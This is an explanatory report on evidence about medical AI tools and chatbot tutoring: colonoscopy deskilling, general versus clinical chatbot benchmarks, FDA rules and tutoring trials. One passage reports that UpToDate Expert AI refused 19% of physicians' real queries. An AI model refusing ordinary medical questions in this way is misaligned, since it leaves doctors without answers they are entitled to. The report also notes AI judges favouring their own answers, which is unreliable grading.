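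Hospitals could also track how well doctors perform without the software, but this is difficult to do for individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor, a hospital would need more than 800 unaided examinations from before the software arrived and more than 800 from afterwards. The busiest doctor in the Norwegian trial did 325 in a phase. Audits of whole departments are more realistic, and they should count large or advanced growths separately.

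Scoring the inspection itself might give an answer sooner. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that rates how thoroughly doctors examine the folds of the bowel. Among 11 doctors, its scores correlated strongly with their past detection rates (0.85). Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) announced another tool that assesses quality from video. A program that can distinguish good doctors from weaker ones won't necessarily detect one doctor getting worse, so hospitals would need to test this first.

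Software can also coach doctors on technique. In a randomised trial that Zhang and colleagues cite, a system that warned doctors when they withdrew the camera too fast more than doubled the odds of finding an adenoma. This approach might build better habits than drawing boxes around polyps, but the trial only tested doctors while the system was running, so it doesn't show that the habits last without it.

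Training is another option. The ESGE has published a curriculum on using AI safely, which covers both distrust of the software and over-reliance on it, but there is little evidence yet that such courses preserve skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest software that explains its output, but El‐Sayed and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of people working with AI in many fields that found no significant benefit from explanations.

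For trainees, the question is whether they learn to find polyps themselves or only to respond to the software's boxes. The Norwegian doctors' gain disappeared when the software was removed, much like that of pupils who do well only while a chatbot is helping them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result: doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the work of only six doctors, so the difference could easily be due to the individual doctors rather than their training.

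## General-purpose chatbots against specialised medical tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are chatbots for doctors. A doctor types a question, such as which antibiotic suits a patient with weak kidneys, and gets a written answer based on medical literature. Many doctors also put questions to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Adam Rodman, a physician quoted in Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

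In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which three general-purpose models outperformed both products. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, and within weeks another team reported the opposite result.

Both products accept any medical question, so neither is narrow in the way the retinal program is, and the study can't show how a chatbot compares with a model trained for a single task. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out in the study's published *Peer Review File* that both are language models at their core. Their makers have not disclosed the base models or how they were adapted. The headline of Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a German news report, calls them small language models, but their size isn't public.

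### What the June 2026 study found

The study began as a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which tested older models. The published version used three sets of questions.

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. In HealthBench, a model writes a reply to a health question, and a judge checks the reply against criteria set by physicians. The researchers took 500 questions from each, plus 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York had typed into the hospital's own secure version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers to the clinicians' questions, with three rating each answer. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had written the answer.

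The MedQA and HealthBench scores below are from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' scores are from the *Peer Review File*. Google's AI Overview is the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

| | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
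| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

General-purpose chatbots and specialised medical tools score almost the same on MedQA. Claude got 451 questions right and OpenEvidence got 448, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, but language models scored the answers.

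The real queries are the study's best evidence. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were by a single point. An average over 100 questions can still be reliable when single ratings are noisy, provided the noise isn't biased towards either group.

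OpenEvidence fell furthest behind on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them.

UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the three general models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. Its ranking may depend heavily on how the physicians scored refusals. If each refusal got the lowest mark on every measure, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, slightly better than Gemini's overall score. A doctor might reasonably prefer a tool that refuses a question to one that guesses, but refusing a fifth of questions makes a tool less useful.

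The physicians found no significant differences in harmful content or invented facts, but with only 100 queries, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare but serious errors.

### Objections to the study

Both MedQA and HealthBench are public, so models may have seen the questions and answers during training. The journal's reviewers raised this before publication, and Daniel Nadler, a co-founder of OpenEvidence, later accused the researchers of "naked intellectual dishonesty" over it. Vishwanath and colleagues had added the hospital queries, which had never been public, partly to address this problem. The general models still scored higher on them. This is good evidence against the claim that prior exposure explains the ranking, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores on the two public tests. The researchers also noted that some makers of clinical tools advertise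 their own results on MedQA-style questions.

The use of AI judges is harder to defend. In the first version of the study, GPT-4.1 did all the grading and GPT-5 came top. OpenAI developed both models and HealthBench. After a reviewer objected, the researchers switched to a majority vote by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the three general models they were testing, so each helped to grade its own answers. The reviewer thought this was better than a single judge but still wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. Another reviewer doubted that HealthBench's marks for communication were fair to products designed for professionals, if those marks partly reward explaining things to patients.

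The systems also ran under different conditions. The researchers sent questions to the general models through an API, a direct connection between programs, with web search switched on. They typed questions to the clinical tools into a browser by hand because, they said, those tools had no public API. Hidden instructions and length limits in the browser may affect the answers. Some of the clinical tools' answers were also several months older. The researchers used the general models in February 2026, but collected answers from OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026, and from UpToDate in November 2025 and February 2026.

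UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the test on real queries and that it had no rigorous reference standard. The researchers had released their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not all 100, so outsiders can't check whether the queries were typical or rescore the answers. But if all the questions were public, developers could train future models on them, and the set would lose its main advantage.

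OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for an API to power a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the institution required. Even if the company's account is right, the physicians who scored the answers didn't know which system had written them, so any bias would more likely have come from the choice of questions. That is another reason to release the full set.

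A published response by Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati, as described in Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, raised the broader objection that the benchmarks covered so little that the study's conclusion was open to question. The researchers had already moved some way towards this view during peer review, when they limited their claim about general models to "particular tasks" and removed a sentence predicting that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models would become increasingly artificial.

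### The rival study

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers without the systems' names and chose the better one on five measures, or called it a tie. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

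The main result was each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, this was +25 points for OpenEvidence, about −2 for both Claude and Gemini, and −21 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, +39 points, on source quality. Ties were common. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 15% of the time, and saw no difference 40% of the time.

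No author worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. About half the physicians already had OpenEvidence accounts, and those without accounts preferred OpenEvidence by a smaller margin.

The physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five measures, so they may not have checked the answers very carefully. Length also affected the ratings. Every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain some of its poor result. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length can't explain its lead over them.

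Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of system that performed better in that study. The New York clinicians had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and the doctors in the other study OpenEvidence. People probably learn what a tool is good at and ask it more questions of that kind. If so, both results could be correct for the questions each study used.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagree about HealthBench. AI judges using fixed criteria put OpenEvidence at least 14 points behind every general model. But physicians who compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions side by side preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of +14 points for accuracy. The two teams used different samples of questions and different versions of some models, but the scoring method probably matters too.

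Feng and colleagues tested AI judges by having the three general models rate the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models generally rated OpenEvidence best, so AI judges don't always favour general-purpose systems. But they ranked the other systems quite differently from the physicians, and GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers. Even the three models' combined rankings had practically no correlation with the physicians' (about −0.07). This is a good reason to discount the HealthBench scores in the *Nature Medicine* study, which came from a similar panel of AI judges.

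### Newer models and the value of medical training

Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model released in June 2026. Their benchmark has three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model has to recall a guideline. At the next, it receives a short case and a clear question. At the hardest, it receives a patient's full laboratory report and isn't told what the problem is.

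All ten systems answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly, so such questions no longer distinguish good systems from weaker ones. The systems earned 29% to 66% of the available points on the short cases and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports. They usually noticed the abnormal results but often failed to give the recommendations physicians had specified. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on recommendations but earned only 25% of the points.

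Baichuan-M4 came first overall with 56%. OpenEvidence was second with 44.9%, only just ahead of the general-purpose Kimi K3 with 44.6%. OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports but seventh on the short cases, so the best choice for a hospital could depend on what it wanted the tool to do.

Models lost points if they didn't name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the instructions had only asked them to interpret the case. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean the answers were wrong. Doctors didn't take the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

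Comparing finished products can't show whether medical training helps, because the products differ in many other ways. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes this point about its own results. Most medical models did no better than several general ones, but they also differed in age, size and overall ability.

Google made the MedGemma family of models by giving extra medical training to Gemma 3, its freely available general model. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised the smallest version's MedQA score from 52.4% to 64.1%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 93.9%. Medical training improved the small model, but not enough to make up for the difference in size and general ability.

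In psychiatry, too, the general-purpose model scored higher overall. GPT-5 averaged 84.5% on *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), and MedGemma averaged 78.5%. But MedGemma was better at assigning specific disorders to a case, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.52. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect. Both models got the complete list of disorders right in only 45% of cases, so MedGemma's advantage came mostly from lists that were partly correct.

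### Medical images

General models have been weaker on images than on text. In 2025 *Radiology's Last Exam*, by Datta and colleagues, tested doctors and AI models on 50 difficult radiology cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. But later that year the same group reported that Gemini 3 Pro got about half of the cases right, more than the trainees. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, these figures don't measure how often a model would be wrong on routine scans.

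MedGemma beat far larger general models on several kinds of image. The table compares its smallest version, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with the Gemma model it came from and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chest X-ray rows give F1 scores multiplied by 100, and the others give the percentage of correct answers.

| | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
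| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 48.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 50.1 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Tissue under the microscope | 69.8 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| Retinal photographs | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 |
| Skin photographs | 71.8 | 52.5 | 81.0 |

The two X-ray rows are the fairest test, because MedGemma had not trained on any images from those collections. It had trained on other images from the same sources as the tissue, retinal and skin tests, which probably gave it an advantage, though it still scored lower than Gemini on skin. The overall pattern likely arises because the internet has plenty of medical text but far fewer labelled scans, so general models learn less about scans. Skin photographs look more like the everyday pictures in their training data.

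Google made all the models in the table and ran the tests. It also compared MedGemma with general models from 2025, and newer ones may have caught up.

MedGemma can answer questions, describe images and write reports, so it is not a single-task model either. Sellergren and colleagues note that a classifier built for one task might do better than a model that must answer in text. These scores are not evidence that MedGemma could replace the retinal program in a clinic without further training. In a separate test, experts judged that 81% of its chest X-ray reports would lead to decisions at least as good as those based on the original radiologist's report.

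The evidence for specialisation is therefore stronger for images than for text, but it supports training models on medical data more than it supports limiting them to one task. Researchers could test the effect of that limit more directly by comparing current general models with authorised single-task devices on the same patients.

### What happens when people use a chatbot

A model can answer well without helping the person using it. In the GPT-4 trial described at the start, access to the model barely helped doctors, although the model alone scored far higher than they did. The trial dates from 2023, so it shows little about what current models can do, but its design may explain part of the gap. The researchers gave the model each complete case with prepared instructions, while the doctors decided for themselves what to ask and whether to believe the reply.

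This gap isn't inevitable. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points on cases about managing a patient's care.

In a trial published in 2026, members of the public did much worse at assessing medical problems than the models they used. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

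| | Relevant condition named | Right level of care chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Some left out important details when they described the problem. Others got a correct suggestion from the chatbot, along with some wrong ones, and didn't pick it. A more accurate model would not by itself stop people from passing over correct suggestions. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, but researchers would have to test them with real users to find out.

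Doctors can also trust a chatbot too much. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, the ones mentioned above who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They all worked through six written cases with a chatbot's advice, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This half scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, so the training didn't fully protect them from bad advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

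Benchmarks also leave out much of what doctors would use these tools for. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes an evaluation of 95 language models on 87 tasks built from real clinical data. Even the strongest models were unreliable on tasks that resembled everyday medical records rather than examination questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an AI researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' health. Rodman thinks this may be the wrong thing to ask of OpenEvidence and UpToDate, since nobody expects a reference work to affect outcomes by itself. This seems fair when a doctor is looking up a dose, but less convincing when the doctor asks what is wrong with a particular patient, because the answer could change the treatment.

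### Why open-ended tools are hard to validate

Unlike the retinal program, a medical chatbot has no short list of inputs and outputs to test. A doctor can ask about any disease, leave out a crucial fact or ask a follow-up that changes the meaning of the first question. A good score on questions about drug doses doesn't show that the chatbot can plan cancer treatment.

Many answers also have no agreed reference standard. Experts can establish whether a retina shows disease, but they often disagree about which of two paragraphs gives better advice. In both studies of OpenEvidence, the physicians agreed only modestly with one another. This disagreement makes small differences between products hard to detect and allows qualities such as length and fluency to affect the result.

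Rare errors are also hard to rule out. If testers ask 100 questions and find no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Doctors ask OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues, so a 3% rate would mean more than 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions with no dangerous answers, and experts would have to check every answer.

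The products also change quickly. Between the preprint in December 2025 and publication in June 2026, the New York researchers replaced all three general models with newer versions. The rival study appeared the same month and included newer versions of GPT and Claude. A company can change a chatbot's instructions, search system or base model without changing the product's name, and any of these changes could make an earlier test out of date.

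A developer can reduce these problems by restricting the tool. A chatbot that only checks drug interactions, refuses other questions and shows the source for each answer is much easier to test. But a restricted tool leaves some questions unanswered, as UpToDate's refusals show, and users who want a broader tool can easily open a general chatbot instead.

### How the FDA treats decision support and chatbots

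The retinal program needed FDA authorisation, but a chatbot that advises doctors may not. In 2016 the US Congress decided that some decision-support software is not a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
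- It supports recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions strictly and generally regarded software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The FDA relaxed this in revised guidance in January 2026, which says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

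The conditions classify products by what they do and who uses them, regardless of whether they contain a language model. A program that checks mammograms for cancer is a device because it analyses images, however narrow and well tested it is, while a chatbot that answers doctors' written questions about any disease might not be. The law therefore requires more evidence for some narrow tools than for much broader ones, on the theory that a doctor can check written reasoning more easily than a calculation on an image.

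Software that gives patients advice about diagnosis or treatment doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA decides whether to regulate it largely by its intended use, which the agency judges mainly from the maker's claims. A company that sells a chatbot to diagnose chest X-rays needs authorisation, but one that sells a general assistant without making medical claims generally doesn't, even though its customers can upload an X-ray and ask what it shows. In November 2024 the FDA asked outside advisers about generative AI in medical devices, and a year later it asked about the technology's use in mental health.

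Much depends on doctors being able to review the basis for a tool's recommendation. OpenEvidence supplies references, which help. But in the rival study, physicians barely agreed on which answers were easier to verify, with a kappa of 9% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. Being able to review the advice may also not be enough. In the trial with planted errors, doctors had time to examine the advice and training in how to question it, but still followed some of the mistakes.

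## Tutoring software, from models of student knowledge to chatbots

Tutoring software is older than most of the medical tools described so far. Since the 1990s, programs have estimated what each pupil knows and used the estimate to choose the next problem. Chatbots built on general-purpose language models reached schools in 2023 and can discuss a problem with a pupil in ordinary language.

Both kinds of software try to provide some of the benefits of a human tutor at a lower price. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites evidence that tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) on average. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 62nd percentile. But intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year.

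### How a classic tutoring system works

The developers of a classic tutoring system write a fixed list of skills, such as adding fractions with different denominators, and tag each problem with the skill it needs. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the probability that the pupil has mastered that skill. Once the estimate is high enough, the software moves on to another skill, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains.

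The standard way to calculate this estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey, traces to a 1994 paper by Corbett and Anderson. It treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and uses four probabilities:

- $P(L_0)$, the prior, is the chance that the pupil knows the skill before practising it.
- $P(G)$, the guess rate, is the chance of a correct answer from a pupil who doesn't know the skill.
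- $P(S)$, the slip rate, is the chance of a wrong answer from a pupil who does.
- $P(T)$, the learning rate, is the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill learns it from one attempt.

Developers can estimate all four from the answers of earlier pupils, for example with the free software described in *pyBKT* (2021). If $P(L)$ is the current estimate of mastery, the new estimate after a correct answer is:

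$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)\,(1-P(S))}{P(L)\,(1-P(S)) + (1-P(L))\,P(G)}$$

After a wrong answer it is:

$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(L)\,P(S)}{P(L)\,P(S) + (1-P(L))\,(1-P(G))}$$

The software then allows for the chance that the pupil learned something from the attempt:

$$P(L_{\text{next}}) = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \bigl(1-P(L \mid \text{answer})\bigr)\,P(T)$$

A correct answer is evidence that a student has mastered a skill, much as a positive medical test is evidence of disease. The formula for the probability of mastery after a correct answer has the same form as the one for positive predictive value, with the prior estimate of mastery in place of prevalence and lucky guesses in place of false positives.

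Take a pupil with a prior of 0.40, a guess rate of 0.20, a slip rate of 0.10 and a learning rate of 0.15.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the skill and gives this answer | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Doesn't know it and gives this answer | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 |
| Estimate given the answer | 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75 | 0.04 ÷ 0.52 = 0.077 |
| Estimate after the learning step | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79 | 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.15 = 0.22 |

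A second correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.95. If the software required 0.95, the pupil would finish the skill after two problems, although a pupil who knew nothing would guess both answers correctly about one time in 25. A pupil who got the first problem wrong would then need three correct answers in a row to reach 0.95.

The standard version of the method is simple because it assumes, for example, that pupils never forget a skill they have learned. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes that this version also uses the same guess, slip and learning rates for everyone, and *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) adds that mastery of one skill does not affect the estimate for another. Some later versions relax these assumptions. A wrong estimate does limited harm here because it only makes a pupil practise too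 much or too little. Errors can do more harm when software grades pupils or predicts who will drop out.

Nobody can observe mastery directly, so developers check whether the model predicts a pupil's next answer. A model can predict answers well without helping anyone learn, much as a sepsis model can rank patients well without saving lives, so it takes a trial to find out whether pupils learn more.

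### Cognitive Tutor's first and second years

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I is an American course that combines mastery-based software with a textbook and ordinary lessons. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran one of the largest trials of such a product, randomly assigning schools to use it or keep their existing course. EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013) reports that the study began in 2006 and involved 17,000 pupils over two years.

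Pane and colleagues found no effect in the first year. In the second year, high-school pupils using Cognitive Tutor scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in algebra, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a US government review, found that the high-school study met its standards "without reservations".

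The pupils were different each year, so the second group hadn't used the software for longer, but their teachers had already taught with it for a year. The obvious explanation is that teachers needed time to fit the software into their lessons. The trial can't confirm this, because the researchers didn't randomly vary teachers' experience, and chance may account for some of the difference. But if this explanation is right, a one-year trial would have wrongly suggested that the product didn't work.

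### Learning loss when the chatbot is taken away

A chatbot can answer questions that the developers of a classic system never anticipated, but it can also do the pupil's work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how pupils manage without a chatbot after practising with one. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of their maths course.

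Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All three groups then took a test without AI.

According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well as the control group on the test.

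Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The pupils probably never learned the material properly, rather than losing a skill they once had, which is the worry about colonoscopists who work with AI.

Both chatbots used GPT-4, so the difference must come from how the researchers set them up. Restricting a general model therefore prevented most of the harm but produced no clear benefit. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest once they realised GPT Tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

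Other studies point to the same problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's maths and reading while they had it, but made them less persistent and less accurate afterwards. The study's own data come from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, where students have spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them since ChatGPT's release. This evidence is weaker because it doesn't come from a randomised experiment, but it covers almost three years of ordinary use.

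### Chatbots that work through a human tutor

Tutor CoPilot gives advice only to the tutor. When a pupil makes a mistake in an online chat, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for more or ignore them all. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 783 tutors access to the tool for about seven weeks. The tutors worked with 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12, mostly from poorer families in the southern United States.

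Pupils had to pass a short quiz before moving to the next lesson. They passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't. For pupils whose tutors had the lowest ratings beforehand, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

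Wang and colleagues originally planned to use the end-of-year maths test as their main outcome, and it showed no significant improvement. This is weak evidence against the tool, because pupils kept switching between tutors who had it and tutors who didn't. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would add 0.024 standard deviations, which is very small.

LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching, writes messages to pupils itself. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi tested it with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil in the control group made a mistake, the platform showed a prewritten hint. Other pupils got a live chat. The platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a human to approve, edit or replace.

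| Share of pupils answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Live help was clearly better than a hint at getting pupils through the current unit. The last row is a better measure of learning, because the pupils answered a new question on a new topic. On that measure, the 95% interval for LearnLM's lead over human tutors runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, although Google and Eedi describe the result as a clear advantage for LearnLM. The pupils also answered this question on the same day, so the result is weak evidence of what they remembered later.

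The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They most often edited a draft to stop LearnLM from asking yet another question of a pupil who was getting frustrated or had already understood. Google and Eedi found five factual errors and nothing harmful, but they seem to have looked for errors only in the drafts that tutors had changed. If so, the count leaves out any errors in the drafts that tutors approved.

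### Larger and longer trials from 2026

LearnLM's chats started automatically after a pupil made a mistake, whereas most products wait for pupils to ask for help, and many don't ask. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the chatbot on the Khan Academy learning site, for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly assigned year groups either to use it during daily remedial maths sessions or to continue as usual, often with software that had no chatbot.

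Pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, rising to 0.08 in the second year. For a pupil who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14. Khan Academy emphasises the 0.14 estimate and notes that the comparison group used other educational software. That is a fair point, but the estimate measures the combined effect of the practice and the chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low say the gains are about what they would expect from Khan Academy without AI. They base this on a separate study without random assignment, so it doesn't prove that the chatbot added nothing.

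Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but spent an average of two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

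An experiment in the same Tennessee district isolated the chatbot's effect better. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave more than 6,000 pupils the same maths software, NUMI, and randomly chose which of them also got its chatbot. Separately, they required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. All the pupils took a short test about a week later.

Pupils with the chatbot worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. The best evidence of a benefit on the later test came from pupils who also had to answer three questions in a row correctly. On the first exercise they had practised, they scored about three percentage points higher than similar pupils without the chatbot. The researchers call this result only marginally significant, and it was one of several comparisons, so it could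 easily be due to chance. The three-in-a-row rule gave pupils a reason to understand the help they received, since they would have to solve the next problem themselves.

Google DeepMind has reported a larger effect from Sierra Leone. *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), a secondhand account from The Context, describes an eight-week trial of 1,763 pupils at 12 schools. Pupils using the company's Guided Learning tool gained 0.258 standard deviations in maths compared with the control group, and the strongest pupils gained most. The article equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The same effect would equal fewer years of progress where pupils usually learn faster.

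Results for older students are also mixed. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school pupils and another that reduced college students' engagement and grades. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results in supervised exams among 7,200 students whose instructors designed their own AI tools. As in the RAND trial, the teachers may have mattered as much as the technology. Because the instructors built different tools, other universities can't tell from the overall result which one to copy.

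### What counts as evidence of learning

A tutoring product works if pupils can later do more without its help than they could have done otherwise. Practice scores can't show this, and neither can meeting a program's definition of mastery. In the Turkish trial, both groups with AI did much better in practice, but neither did better on the test. Classic software has the same problem. The three-in-a-row rule in NUMI raised the share of pupils who reached that target by 28.7 percentage points, but did not by itself clearly improve their results a week later.

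Pupils' satisfaction is also a poor guide to learning. In the Tutor CoPilot study, they rated their sessions an average of nearly 4.8 out of 5 whether or not the tutor had the tool, but they passed more quizzes when the tutor had it.

A good test should therefore come after a delay, use new problems and allow no AI. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers often evaluate how well a chatbot teaches, but much more rarely measure whether people learn, especially whether they can use what they learned later or on other problems. But strong studies are becoming more common. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies in November, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools.

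In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British pupils revising for science exams with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test didn't take the last one, and more of those who dropped out were in the control group. Their absence could have made the effect look larger or smaller than it was.

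Results also depend on what AI tutors are compared with. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI with expert human tutors among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an exam for applicants to American graduate schools, and found equivalent gains. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, while human tutors cost $4.81. Adults studying for a standardised exam are presumably more willing to ask for help than a 12-year-old in a remedial class. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports a study in which an AI tool taught maths less well than human teachers and struggled to give good feedback.

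### How scripted tutors and chatbots fail

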